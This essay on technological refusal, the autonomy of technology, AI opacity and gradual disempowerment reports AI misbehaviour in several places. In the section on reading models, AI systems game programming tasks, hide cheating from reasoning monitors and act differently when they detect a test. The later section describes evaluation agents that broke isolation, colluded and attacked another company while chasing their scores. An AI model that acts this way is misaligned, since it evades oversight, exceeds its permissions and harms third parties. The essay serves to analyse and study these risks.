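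The bans did not stop the Chinese scientist He Jiankui, who announced in November 2018 that he had edited embryos that became twin girls. A court sentenced him to three years in prison. The authorities learned of the work only after the children were born, so others who kept quiet might have gone undetected. There has also been little reason to edit embryos so far, because most couples who risk passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos screened instead, and nobody can reliably edit an embryo to make a child cleverer or stronger. By late 2025 an American start-up, Preventive, had raised about $30 million to study embryo editing, so legislators may yet find the bans harder to maintain.

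AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the value forgone by countries that refused nuclear power at between $1 billion and $10 billion a year, along with 1,000 to 10,000 lives, mainly because people burned dirtier fuels. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) gives tens of billions a year for some countries, so these figures are rough. In 1978 Austrians voted by 50.5% to 49.5% against starting a reactor the country had already built, and it never ran. Italy closed its reactors after a referendum in 1987. In 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan, Germany decided to close all its reactors. It shut the last three in April 2023 despite an energy crisis.

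Austria's vote is good evidence against the strongest claims about momentum, since the money had already been spent and the staff trained. It is less clear that these countries chose well, because coal smoke kills far more people per unit of electricity than nuclear power does. Refusal is also not always permanent. In 2025 Italy's government approved a draft law that would allow nuclear power to return.

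President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers doubted that such weapons would add much to a nuclear arsenal, and feared that developing them would show poorer countries how to acquire a cheap means of mass killing. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, banned the weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff, many of them in an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

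The game between North and South would predict this result when neither can inspect the other. The Soviet programme shows that an unverified promise can be unreliable. It also suggests that the weapons were less useful than their builders believed, because the United States held back while its main rival cheated for almost two decades, yet it lost no territory or influence as a result.

### Whether the temptations were strong

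Substitutes existed in all five cases. Refrigerators still worked without CFCs, passengers still crossed the Atlantic, and Italians still had electric light. People find it much easier to refuse a technology if they can get most of its benefits another way.

The people who made these decisions also seldom stood to profit from the technology. Korzekwa observes that regulators take the blame for approving something harmful but get little credit for approving something good, so they have a strong reason to refuse. He adds that refusal can reinforce itself. Engineers usually learn to build a technology more cheaply as they build more of it, and nuclear power followed this pattern until about 1970. Regulation and protest then reduced the number of new plants, which gave engineers fewer chances to learn, and high costs gave customers another reason to buy something else. This process is the reverse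 of the increasing returns that Arthur describes.

A list of technologies that people resisted will contain many that were easy to resist. Korzekwa accepts much of this objection. He says the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show strong resistance to temptation is that it is uncertain who could have captured the gains. For instance, a vaccine company that saved lives by finishing its trials two months earlier would not necessarily have earned more. Dafoe's theory also allows for refusals in which people gave up little.

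The objection does not rule out every case. Korzekwa estimates that cooling the planet by geoengineering, for example by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. A country that received only a twentieth of those benefits would still get at least $50 billion a year, five times the highest cost. Most of the benefits lie decades ahead, and he is not surprised that nobody has acted yet, though he is surprised by how little research scientists did while the subject was taboo. After the prominent chemist Paul Crutzen wrote about it in 2006, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years.

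Nuclear weapons are a harder test because they bear directly on a country's survival. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. Sweden and South Korea ended their programmes, and South Africa dismantled six finished bombs. Some of these governments could rely on American protection instead, and South Africa's rulers saw their main military threats recede. Even so, dozens of states that could afford a bomb have gone without one for half a century, which is difficult to explain if competition always forces states to adopt powerful technologies.

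No one knows how many other cases there are. Maas, a researcher on AI governance, has collected about 160 candidates for a study of delayed, restrained or abandoned technologies, but says that many need much more investigation. Such lists may include technologies that didn't work well enough. They also probably miss some real refusals, because committees that quietly turn down a project leave few records.

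### Whether people can uninvent a technology

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that it is partly wrong to assume that nobody can destroy the knowledge of how to make nuclear weapons. Most people make this assumption, even though they accept that a country can destroy its bombs, as South Africa did. Ellul's law that technical progress is irreversible also rests on it.

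"Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons" distinguishes explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which they can't fully put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle. If tacit knowledge is essential to making nuclear weapons, and a generation or two of designers retire without training successors, later designers would have to reinvent part of the technology even if every document survived.

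MacKenzie and Spinardi draw part of their evidence from the Manhattan Project, the wartime American effort to build the bomb. By 1943 physicists understood the underlying physics well. Writing in The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the Los Alamos laboratory because its task would be too easy. The first plan for the laboratory provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, most of whom were needed for practical problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of weapons laboratories, who stressed judgement that comes only with experience. Even the Soviet and British programmes, which started by trying to copy an American design, had to rediscover much of what the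 Americans had learned.

In the version of their article reprinted in MacKenzie's book, MacKenzie and Spinardi give three reasons not to exaggerate the effect of lost skills. Later designers would know that nuclear weapons can be built, which the first designers did not. They could learn some of the skills in civil nuclear power and other industries. And nobody can rule out an easier route than the ones governments have taken so far. MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that lost skills would make rearming slower and harder, which would give inspectors a better chance of noticing.

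They also thought that the nuclear powers might lose skills by accident once they stopped testing. The US Government Accountability Office reported a similar case in 2009. Officials needed a material code-named Fogbank to refurbish old warheads and found that they no longer knew how to make it. The nuclear weapons agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone who had worked on it in the 1980s had retired or left. Recovering the method cost tens of millions of dollars and delayed the work by at least a year. The case supports both halves of the argument, since the knowledge was lost and a determined government recovered it.

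Uninvention therefore depends on people continuing not to want the technology. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the loss of tacit knowledge as one part of a larger task, in which a country would also dismantle the institutions behind its weapons and change what the weapons mean to people. In Hughes's terms, it would have to remove the momentum of the whole system.

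### What the critics themselves proposed

Ellul called his ethic of restraint "non-power", meaning that people should sometimes choose not to do what they are able to do. He practised it locally in the 1970s, when he and his friend Bernard Charbonneau campaigned against a state plan to develop the coast of Aquitaine for mass tourism. The main objection, from Dafoe, is that people who give up power may lose out to rivals. The restraint cases suggest that this risk varies a great deal. A town that leaves its beaches undeveloped risks some income, while a country that disarms next to a hostile neighbour may risk its existence. Ellul valued restraint for its own sake and gave little help in telling such situations apart.

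Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, wanted societies to set limits on their tools. In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) he argued that a tool can serve people well up to a certain size or speed, beyond which it makes them dependent and begins to defeat its own purpose. He often used cars as an example, and calculated that a typical American man devoted 1,600 hours a year to his car, including the hours he worked to pay for it, and travelled 7,500 miles, an average of less than 5 miles an hour.

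By Illich's own figures, the car is still faster than walking, because 7,500 miles on foot at 3 miles an hour would take 2,500 hours. A bicycle at 10 miles an hour would take 750 hours, plus a few hours' work to pay for it. Many of those miles were necessary only because cars had spread homes, shops and jobs far apart. Illich proposed limiting all traffic to roughly the speed of a bicycle.

People can apply a rule like Illich's speed limit without predicting every effect of a technology. But someone has to set the limit and enforce it on those who would rather go faster. Illich hoped that citizens would agree on limits through ordinary politics and law. If most of them want the car, a government could impose his speed limit only by overruling them, which would conflict with the aim of freeing people from domination by their tools.

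Winner proposed something much more modest, which he called "epistemological Luddism" after the English workers who broke machines in the 1810s, though he did not want to break any himself. People would disconnect from an important system for a week or a month, notice what became difficult and what became possible, and then decide what they wanted back. Nordmann quotes Winner's explanation that unplugging a system for a while can create "the space and opportunity for learning". Winner asked each of his students to spend a week without a technology they depended on and to write down what happened.

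The exercise addresses a weakness in Ellul's account, which held that people had adapted to technique too thoroughly to judge it. Someone who puts away her phone for a week can compare life with and without it, but she learns what it is like to be the only person without a phone while her friends still arrange everything by phone. A whole town would have to take part to find out how life would go if nobody had phones, and no town can safely switch off its hospital or water pumps to see what happens. What she learns also gives her no power to change the system, so she may discover that she would be happier in a city with fewer cars and still have to drive to work.

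Feenberg hopes to see technologies redesigned rather than removed. His *Critical Constructivism* describes an approach that combines the constructivists' attention to particular designs and public controversies with the Frankfurt School's criticism of modern society as a whole. The approach tries to answer Winner's complaint without giving up close study. Feenberg argues that the people affected by a technology often know things about it that its designers overlooked, and that they can force changes to the design that take this knowledge into account.

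One of his examples is Minitel, a network of small terminals that the French telephone service began giving to households in the early 1980s. Officials meant people to look up telephone numbers and other information on them, but users found a way to send each other messages, and chatting soon became one of the network's most popular uses. The engineers had to accept that they were running a different system from the one they had designed.

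Nordmann's reading of Winner suggests that letting the public take part in decisions does not guarantee that anyone learns anything. A more serious objection to this approach is that users who redesign a technology may still have no say in whether it exists or whom it harms elsewhere. Minitel's users changed what the network was for, but the state decided to build it, and France Télécom decided to switch it off in 2012.

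## AI systems and AI-written software that people do not fully understand

The engineers who ran Minitel did not expect people to chat on it, but they could explain what the network did with each message because people had written its instructions. AI developers often cannot explain their systems' outputs in this way. Researchers call a system opaque when its users or makers do not understand its workings well enough to explain its outputs. Computer scientists were already arguing in 1960 about whether people control programs whose behaviour they cannot foresee.

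### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who named cybernetics, started the argument in the journal *Science*. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected the common belief that people get out of a machine only what they put in, and can therefore always intervene to change what it does. He conceded that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but they might do so only after it had finished its task, just as a driver may react too late to avoid hitting a wall.

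His evidence was a draughts program from IBM. Such programs score each possible move by adding up factors such as the number of pieces and how freely they can move, with a weight for each factor. If the weights never change, an opponent can learn how the program plays and exploit it. The IBM program also used the record of past games to recalculate its weights, favouring the values that went with winning. After 10 to 20 hours of play, it could beat the man who wrote it.

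Wiener expected people to use learning machines in business and war, where, unlike in draughts, losing does harm. He pointed out that being able to stop a machine is useless if you don't know when to stop it. People with locomotor ataxia, a nerve disorder, cannot stand even if their muscles are healthy, because they get no information about the position of their limbs. Similarly, an operator with a switch within reach could find out too late that he should have used it.

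In one of Wiener's weaker examples, a factory set to produce as many bottles as possible bankrupts its owner, who learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. But the owner could have looked in his warehouse at any time, so the machine's speed did not keep him ignorant. A machine that decides when to launch nuclear missiles is a better example. It would have to learn from war games, because humanity would not survive enough real wars to train it. If the rules for winning the games differed from what the country really wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country, and nobody would have time to correct it.

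Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the draughts program, replied in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules that the programmer specified. According to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, the press had called Wiener a better-educated Samuel Butler, after the Victorian novelist who imagined machines taking control of mankind. Arthur Samuel still held his view when he wrote *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, in which he called an earlier paper of Wiener's level-headed, in contrast with some of Wiener's later papers, including the *Science* article.

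Samuel was right that the program had no will. He wrote the rule for changing its weights and chose the 38 factors it could use. But he could not have predicted the weights it would reach or the moves it would make without running the program, and he lost to it. Wiener's warning requires only that the programmer be unable to make these predictions.

In *Complexity and the Loss of Agency*, Winner quotes Marvin Minsky, a pioneer of AI research at MIT, making this point against Samuel. Minsky accepted that reliable computers do only what people instruct them to do, but denied that the programmer therefore has full knowledge of what will happen, or full responsibility and credit for it. Winner complained that computer scientists delighted in unpredictable programs because they saw such programs as a sign of progress. He asked what would stop such a program from becoming lethal, and noted that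 by Minsky's reasoning its author would not be fully to blame.

But people can be responsible for harm they could not predict. In many countries, someone who keeps a tiger must pay for any injury it causes, however careful they were, because they chose to keep it. Legislators could apply the same rule to a company that releases a program whose behaviour it cannot foresee.

### Programs that grow by patches

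Samuel's program had one author, but Minsky (1967), in *Why Programming Is a Good Medium*, described what happens when a program has many. One of his examples is a program by the researcher Warren Teitelman that solved puzzles and let its user add advice in something close to English. In one such puzzle, missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a two-person boat, and cannibals eat any missionaries they outnumber. After the cannibals had eaten some missionaries, Teitelman told the program to reject moves that left unequal numbers of the two groups on a bank if there were missionaries on both banks.

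The user did not need to know how the program measured progress, or where in the code it did so. But earlier advice might prevent the program from reaching the new rule, and then a missionary would die anyway. The user could then study the whole program or add another piece of advice. Minsky observed that a programmer who keeps adding partly understood fixes loses track of the details and begins "to hope instead of know". He expected this to become more common once several people could work on the same program from different terminals. It would then be wrong to say that a program does only what its programmer told it to do, because "There isn't any one programmer."

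Minsky mostly welcomed this because it let people use computers to work on ideas they had not made precise. His MIT colleague Joseph Weizenbaum thought it was dangerous. Weizenbaum had written ELIZA, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist, and was disturbed by how seriously people took it. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Weizenbaum (1972) described Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics that was based on explicit theories. Unless the program contained an error, a user who thought a result was wrong had to be disagreeing with a particular piece of mathematics. But governments and armies, he wrote, also relied on huge patchworks of programming techniques with no theory behind them, such as the systems that selected targets in Vietnam.

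Weizenbaum developed the argument in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), in a chapter called "Incomprehensible Programs". If nobody understands a program, he wrote, nobody can know the rules it uses to make decisions. The rules also become almost impossible to change, because any large alteration may break the whole system beyond repair, so such systems can only grow. Rough Type's *Eliza's world* quotes a related passage from the book, in which he says that a computer becomes indispensable once an organisation has built enough of its vital parts around it. In Hughes's terms, people's ignorance of how a program works would be a further source of momentum.

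One case in *Autonomous Technology* does not support the argument that complexity removes human control. When the United States secretly bombed Cambodia, the Pentagon's computers turned accurate field reports into false ones, and officials who read the false reports believed them. But the program did what the people who wrote it wanted. It deceived officials because those people kept it secret, and an honest clerk with access to the code could have exposed it.

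Another difficulty is that a program may be clear to some people and incomprehensible to others. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, a thesis that Weizenbaum supervised, gives the example of an airline reservation system, which may be perfectly clear to the clerks who use it every day but not to the analysts who have to modify it. Rosenberg thought that people who depend on a system they cannot follow must either do the computer's work themselves or accept its output uncritically.

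The Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers, has tens of millions of lines of code from thousands of contributors. Nobody understands all of it, but maintainers look after separate parts, test each change and can undo it. They also remove old code, so Weizenbaum was wrong that systems of this kind can only grow. His claim fits some banks better, since they still run programs from the 1970s because replacing them seems too risky.

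### Why a trained model is opaque in a new way

Every patch in one of Minsky's programs was somebody's idea, and a colleague could in principle have asked its author what it was for. The numbers inside a trained AI model have no such authors. To make a language model, engineers write a program that specifies the structure of a network with billions of adjustable numbers, which they call weights, as Samuel did. The weights start at random values. Training then repeats these steps:

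1. The network receives a stretch of text and produces a prediction of the next word or part of a word.
2. The training program measures how far the prediction was from the text's actual next word.
3. It calculates, for every weight, whether a slight increase or a slight decrease would have made the error smaller.
4. It moves each weight a tiny distance in that direction.

After training on trillions of words, the network can predict text very well. A later stage of training favours answers that people or other programs rate highly. People write the training procedure and can explain every line of it, but the procedure sets the weights.

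Each weight in Samuel's program belonged to a factor that he had named, so if the weight for mobility rose, he knew that mobility now counted for more in the program's choices. Engineers do not name the weights in a language model or decide what each one should stand for. If someone asks why a weight is 0.731 and not 0.729, the engineers can say only that training produced that number. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion weights. Looking at one every second would take a person more than 5,500 years and reveal very little.

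Training also weakens Samuel's claim that a machine's apparent intentions come from its programmer. A language model's behaviour depends on text that millions of people wrote, often for purposes that have nothing to do with AI. Its developers choose the text, but no one has read all of it.

Some opacity has other causes. In *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell (2016) distinguished three sources of opacity, which the following examples about bank loans illustrate.

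| Source of opacity | Example | What might reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | A bank refuses to reveal how its model scores borrowers | Disclosure laws and outside auditors |
| Lack of skill | A borrower obtains the code but cannot read it | Education, or help from an expert |
| The model's scale and form | An expert with the code and all the weights cannot say why the model rejected this borrower | Simpler models, or research on how trained models work |

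A remedy for one source may do nothing about another. Some companies publish their models' weights, which ends the secrecy, but experts still cannot explain most outputs. The third source is avoidable for some tasks. The American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that when courts and banks predict how people will behave, a model simple enough to read often does about as well as an opaque one. A bank that uses an opaque model when a simple one would do about as well has chosen not to understand its own decisions. But nobody has found a simple model that can write an essay or a computer program.

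### How much researchers can read from a model

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained models. They look for patterns of activity across many units, called features, rather than inspecting units one at a time, because a single unit usually responds to many unrelated things. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found millions of features in its model Claude 3 Sonnet, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. When they artificially strengthened that feature, the model's output repeatedly mentioned the bridge and sometimes described the model as the bridge itself.

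In March 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, which traced how features affect one another while Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a prompt. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation and drew a graph of which features had influenced which others. They checked the graph by changing features in the original model. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activated features for Texas, which helped produce the answer "Austin". When the researchers swapped in features for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had first identified the state, because a model that had only memorised the answer would not have responded this way.

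Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published were among these successes, and even those graphs captured only part of what the model did. The researchers also said that understanding a graph took a few hours of work, even for prompts of only tens of words. If each graph took three hours, a million prompts would require three million hours.

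Researchers can understand a narrow skill more thoroughly. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, explains in considerable detail how Claude 3.5 Haiku judges when a line of text is full and a new one should start. The model represents the number of characters so far and compares it with the width of the line. This shows that the weights are not inherently unintelligible. But breaking lines is a simple task, and a language model has a vast number of other skills that nobody has studied so closely.

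Asking a model how it reached an answer is easier than examining its internal workings, but its reply may be false. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, Lindsey and colleagues found one set of features that estimated the sum and another that worked out its last digit. Asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in school, adding the units and carrying the one. It had presumably learned this explanation from text that people wrote, separately from learning how to add.

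Many newer models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers can check this text for signs of trouble. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a second model detected cheating on programming tasks much more often when it could read the first model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions. But when the researchers penalised a model for reasoning about cheating, it often kept cheating and stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. Anthropic found the same year that when Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint planted in a question, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time.

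In September 2026 OpenAI reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, its new flagship model, had become harder to monitor. Written reasoning is useful because people can read it without knowing anything about the model's weights. If it becomes less informative as models improve, developers will lose one of their easiest ways to get feedback when mistakes can do more damage.

### What copying and rerunning a model can reveal

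Researchers can experiment on an AI model in ways that historians and sociologists cannot with a society. They can copy the model exactly, give it the same prompt a thousand times, or change one word to see what difference it makes. They can also switch off part of the network or go back to an earlier version. A historian cannot rerun the twentieth century without the car to see how society would have differed. Trained models might therefore become much easier to understand than the technical systems that worried Ellul and Winner, even though people have studied them for only a few years.

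This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks AI must remain a mystery. Developers can also use experiments to control a model without a full theory of how it works, as doctors used trials to learn which anaesthetics were safe. But developers can learn from trials only about situations similar to the ones they tested. People can test every case if the problem is small enough, as with noughts and crosses, which has only 5,478 possible positions. Wiener used it as his example of a game with a complete theory, and *On Controllability of AI* says that people can fully verify, explain and control a program that plays it. A language model can receive far too many different prompts for people to test them all.

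Rare failures are hard to find by testing. Suppose a model does something dangerous once in every 10,000 uses, at random. The chance that 1,000 tests all miss it is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. Developers would need about 30,000 tests for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If people used the model a million times a day, it would fail about 100 times a day.

The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes wrote during safety tests that it seemed to be in a test. A model that can distinguish tests from use might behave well only in tests. Because researchers can copy and probe a model, they can look for this by altering the features that represent being in a test, but they have to find the right features first.

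Copying an AI model does not copy its surroundings. For example, a developer can rerun an AI system that sets a shop's prices, but cannot rerun the customers or the rival shops whose systems respond to it. The autonomy argument is about the AI system together with these surroundings, but researchers can repeat experiments on only part of that whole.

### Code that nobody has read

Programmers can read AI-written code, unlike a model's weights, but they may not have done so. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic (2026) says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its software in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic, which sells Claude to programmers, measured this itself. The figure does not measure how much of the code any employee understands.

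AI that speeds up writing code does not automatically speed up reading it. In a 2006 study of code reviews at Cisco, the company SmartBear found that reviewers missed many more faults when they read faster than about 500 lines an hour. If five programmers each write 100 lines a day, one of them can review all 500 lines in an hour. If AI lets each produce 2,000 lines a day, careful review takes 20 hours, or four hours for each programmer. They can spend half the day reading, ask another AI system to review the code, or approve code they have not read. Rosenberg described similar options.

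There is some evidence that code quality suffers when programmers use AI tools. Hao He and colleagues (2025) compared open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI programming tool, with similar projects that had not. The projects with Cursor added several times as much code in the first month, but this gain disappeared after about two months. There were lasting increases of about 30% in warnings from automatic code checkers and about 40% in the code's complexity. Newer tools may perform better than the study suggests, and projects that chose Cursor may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. Still, the results fit what Minsky would have predicted for a program that grows by partly understood fixes.

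The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in 1985 that the main product of programming is the theory in the programmers' heads, not the code. Someone with this theory knows why each part of the program is as it is and how to change the program when the world changes. Naur thought that a program effectively dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up, even if the code and all the documents survive. His view resembles MacKenzie and Spinardi's account of weapons designers, whose skills disappear if they retire without successors. The blogger Natalie, drawing on Weizenbaum's book, similarly argues that people come to understand a program's logic by writing it. If AI writes the program, there may be no team that ever had the theory.

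Two Anthropic researchers, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin, tested part of this idea in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete two short tasks with an unfamiliar programming library. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without help. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, with the biggest gap on questions about finding errors. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.

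How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Those who asked it to explain things generally scored 65% or more, while those who had it write or fix their code scored below 40%. Shen and Tamkin did not assign people to these approaches, so the more curious participants might have learned more anyway. The experiment covered only one session with one library, so it does not show what happens to an experienced programmer over several years. But the largest loss it found was in debugging, the skill people most need when AI-written code goes wrong.

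Programmers can rely on tests instead of reading every line. This works best when the right result is already known. If a company translates an old program into a new language, it can give both versions the same inputs and compare the outputs. For a new program, somebody has to decide what it should do in each situation and write tests for that. If the same AI system writes both the code and the tests, it may make the same mistake in both, and the tests will pass.

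### The Hugging Face incident

AI agents, systems that act for long periods without supervision, leave people even less opportunity to review what they do. OpenAI's agents probably carried out an attack from 11 to 13 July 2026 on the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not discover its agents' probable role until 20 July, and then moved to contain them, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

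The agents had been taking an evaluation of their computer security skills. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, investigated independently and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the evaluation's scoring worked.

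OpenAI identified its agents nine days after the attack began and four days after the victim had made it public. During that time it had the authority to stop them but did not know that it needed to, the position Wiener compared to ataxia. The agents had left extensive records, which investigators later used to reconstruct their behaviour, but nobody who recognised what the records meant saw them in time to act.

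The incident is weaker evidence that people must understand a model's weights to control it. OpenAI might have noticed the problem without knowing how the models worked inside, by watching for messages between agents that should have had no contact. Hugging Face detected the attack without access to those models. The agents' cooperation was an unexpected interaction of the kind Perrow described, but it lasted for days, whereas operators at a power station usually have much less time to find a fault.

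The OpenAI case met none of the conditions that let people control what they do not fully understand. OpenAI lacked timely feedback, the barriers between the agents did not hold, and the agents worked faster than people checked on them. Stopping the agents also could not undo a break-in at another company. OpenAI paused some of its training in August, only after the harm had occurred.

Some other uses of AI meet these conditions better. Someone who asks a model to draft a letter can read the draft and throw it away, so it hardly matters that nobody can explain how the model chose the words. If she instead asks about a medicine and cannot tell that the answer is wrong, she has no feedback, and the mistake may be irreversible. AI-written software falls in between. A company can divide it into parts, release it to a few customers first and go back to an earlier version if it fails. But going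 back will not recover private customer data that a faulty program has leaked.

Operators can improve these conditions without learning to read a model's weights. They decide how many agents to run, what the agents can access, and how long to let them work before someone checks the results. An evaluation that runs ten agents at a time would take much longer than one that runs 1,200, but a small team could read a much larger share of the agents' messages.

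## How people could lose influence by relying on AI

An operator can control their agents better by running fewer of them and checking them more often. But Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose influence over society even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Companies, governments and audiences would replace people with AI wherever it worked better or cost less, and institutions would gradually have less reason to serve people.

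Kulveit and colleagues think that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present, partly because people vote, choose what to buy and deliberately influence them in other ways. These institutions also depend on human work and thought, so whoever is in charge has to keep enough people healthy, skilled and willing. This dependence also gives people influence, which is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it. In February 1917, for example, demonstrators in Petrograd had little legal say in how Russia was governed, but soldiers stopped shooting at them and joined them. The Tsar could not rule without such soldiers, and he abdicated within days.

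### The economy

Employers pay wages because they need workers, and companies make what ordinary people want because workers spend their wages. Suppose a country's total income is 100, including 60 in wages, and AI raises total income to 400 but wages only to 80. Workers would be a third richer, but their share of income would fall from 60% to 20%, and companies would have more to gain by selling to each other and to the owners of AI. Kulveit and colleagues also expect companies to let AI decide whom to hire and what to invest in, because a manager who insists on approving every decision will be slower than her rivals.

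The AI researcher Andrew Critch described an extreme form of this in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (March 2021). He imagined companies that automate their work and then their management, and trade mostly with one another. They form a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it, and its growth eventually uses up resources that people need to live. Critch calls such a process "agent-agnostic" because it continues no matter which people or machines perform its parts.

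Growth can shift power even if each company's AI serves its shareholders and would pay them dividends or stop if they told it to. Suppose two groups of companies start out the same size and both earn 6% a year. The owners of the first group spend half their earnings, so it grows by 3% a year, while the second group reinvests everything. The second group is twice as large as the first after 24 years and almost 18 times as large after a century. By then the first group's owners are far richer than when they started, but they have to bid for land and electricity against companies that can easily outspend them. This result requires that whoever controls the second group, whether a person or an AI, keeps reinvesting all the profits, and that no government taxes them.

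### The state

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and fight. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the work, a government could ignore its citizens with less risk. Soldiers and police officers can refuse an order, as soldiers in Petrograd did in 1917, but a government could buy machines built to obey. If officials used AI to draft and apply the law, they might also make it too complicated for anyone to follow without AI.

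*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to one that lives on oil revenue, and proposes taxing AI use before governments lose their reason to do so. Its claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong. Saudi Arabia's real situation illustrates the argument better, because the state has used its oil money to give citizens a comfortable life, yet they cannot elect a national parliament.

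Norway found a large oil field in 1969 and remained a democracy, and its parliament decides how much of the oil money the government may spend. Norway had strong institutions before the oil arrived, which suggests that countries could protect themselves by preparing early. But its government still needed citizens' work and taxes, so its history doesn't show what would happen if a government needed neither.

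### Culture and the links between systems

Until recently, songs, stories and political ideas could spread only if people made them and passed them on. A belief that ruined everyone who held it would run short of people to spread it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this limit weakens if AI systems produce and select much of what people read and watch. AI companions could influence people more directly, because someone might trust a companion more than their friends, while the company selling it decides how it behaves.

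People often use one system to correct another. Voters elect governments that regulate companies, and journalists expose corrupt officials. Kulveit and colleagues worry that these corrections could fail together. A company that grows rich from AI can pay lobbyists to weaken regulations, and a government that depends on the company's taxes has reason to listen to them. Voters may learn about the dispute over the regulations from the company's own AI.

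*Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that the process begins with culture, where people form the values they use to govern everything else. In this account, distorted values lead to bad politics and then weak regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI and distorts people's values further. The paper says social media algorithms have already shown that such effects are real, but the evidence is mixed. During the 2020 American election, for instance, researchers showed some Facebook and Instagram users posts in chronological order instead of an algorithm's selection. After three months, they found no detectable effect on political polarisation. The order of causes could also differ between countries, since a government might adopt AI to control its citizens before their culture had changed much.

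### What the argument adds to Ellul and Winner

Like Ellul and Winner, Kulveit and colleagues describe how institutions come to pursue whatever their technical means do well, without anyone intending harm. Winner called this reverse adaptation. But the three accounts differ on how much control people have now. Heystee (2023), in *Jacques Ellul, AI, and the Autonomy of Technique*, argues from Ellul's work that warnings about AI getting out of control come too late, because society is already organised for efficiency rather than human ends. Kulveit and colleagues think that society still serves human ends reasonably well but could stop doing so.

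Kulveit and colleagues can explain more easily than Ellul why technical societies spend so much on schools, hospitals and pensions. Such spending would be odd if efficiency had already displaced human purposes. Ellul could say that schools and hospitals keep the workforce useful. Kulveit and colleagues would largely agree, and would ask what happens to the spending when the workforce is no longer useful. Unlike Ellul, they identify the declining need for people as a cause of lost influence.

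They also propose signs to watch for, such as the share of major company decisions that AI makes and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. Researchers could also measure how much popular culture AI produces, how complicated laws have become, and whether votes still change policy. A country where AI did most of the work for decades while voters went on changing policy as easily as before would count against the theory. By contrast, Ellul's critics complained that no observation could refute his theory.

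But nobody has agreed on how far each measure must move before people have lost something important. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) says that even for military AI, the idea still needs a formal definition. It warns that people might give up authority through changes too small for anyone to notice in time.

### Whether doctors lose skills

People who lose a skill by relying on AI may find it harder to go back to working without AI. The best-known evidence comes from four Polish clinics that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021. Doctors examine the bowel with a camera to find adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and the system marks suspected growths on the screen.

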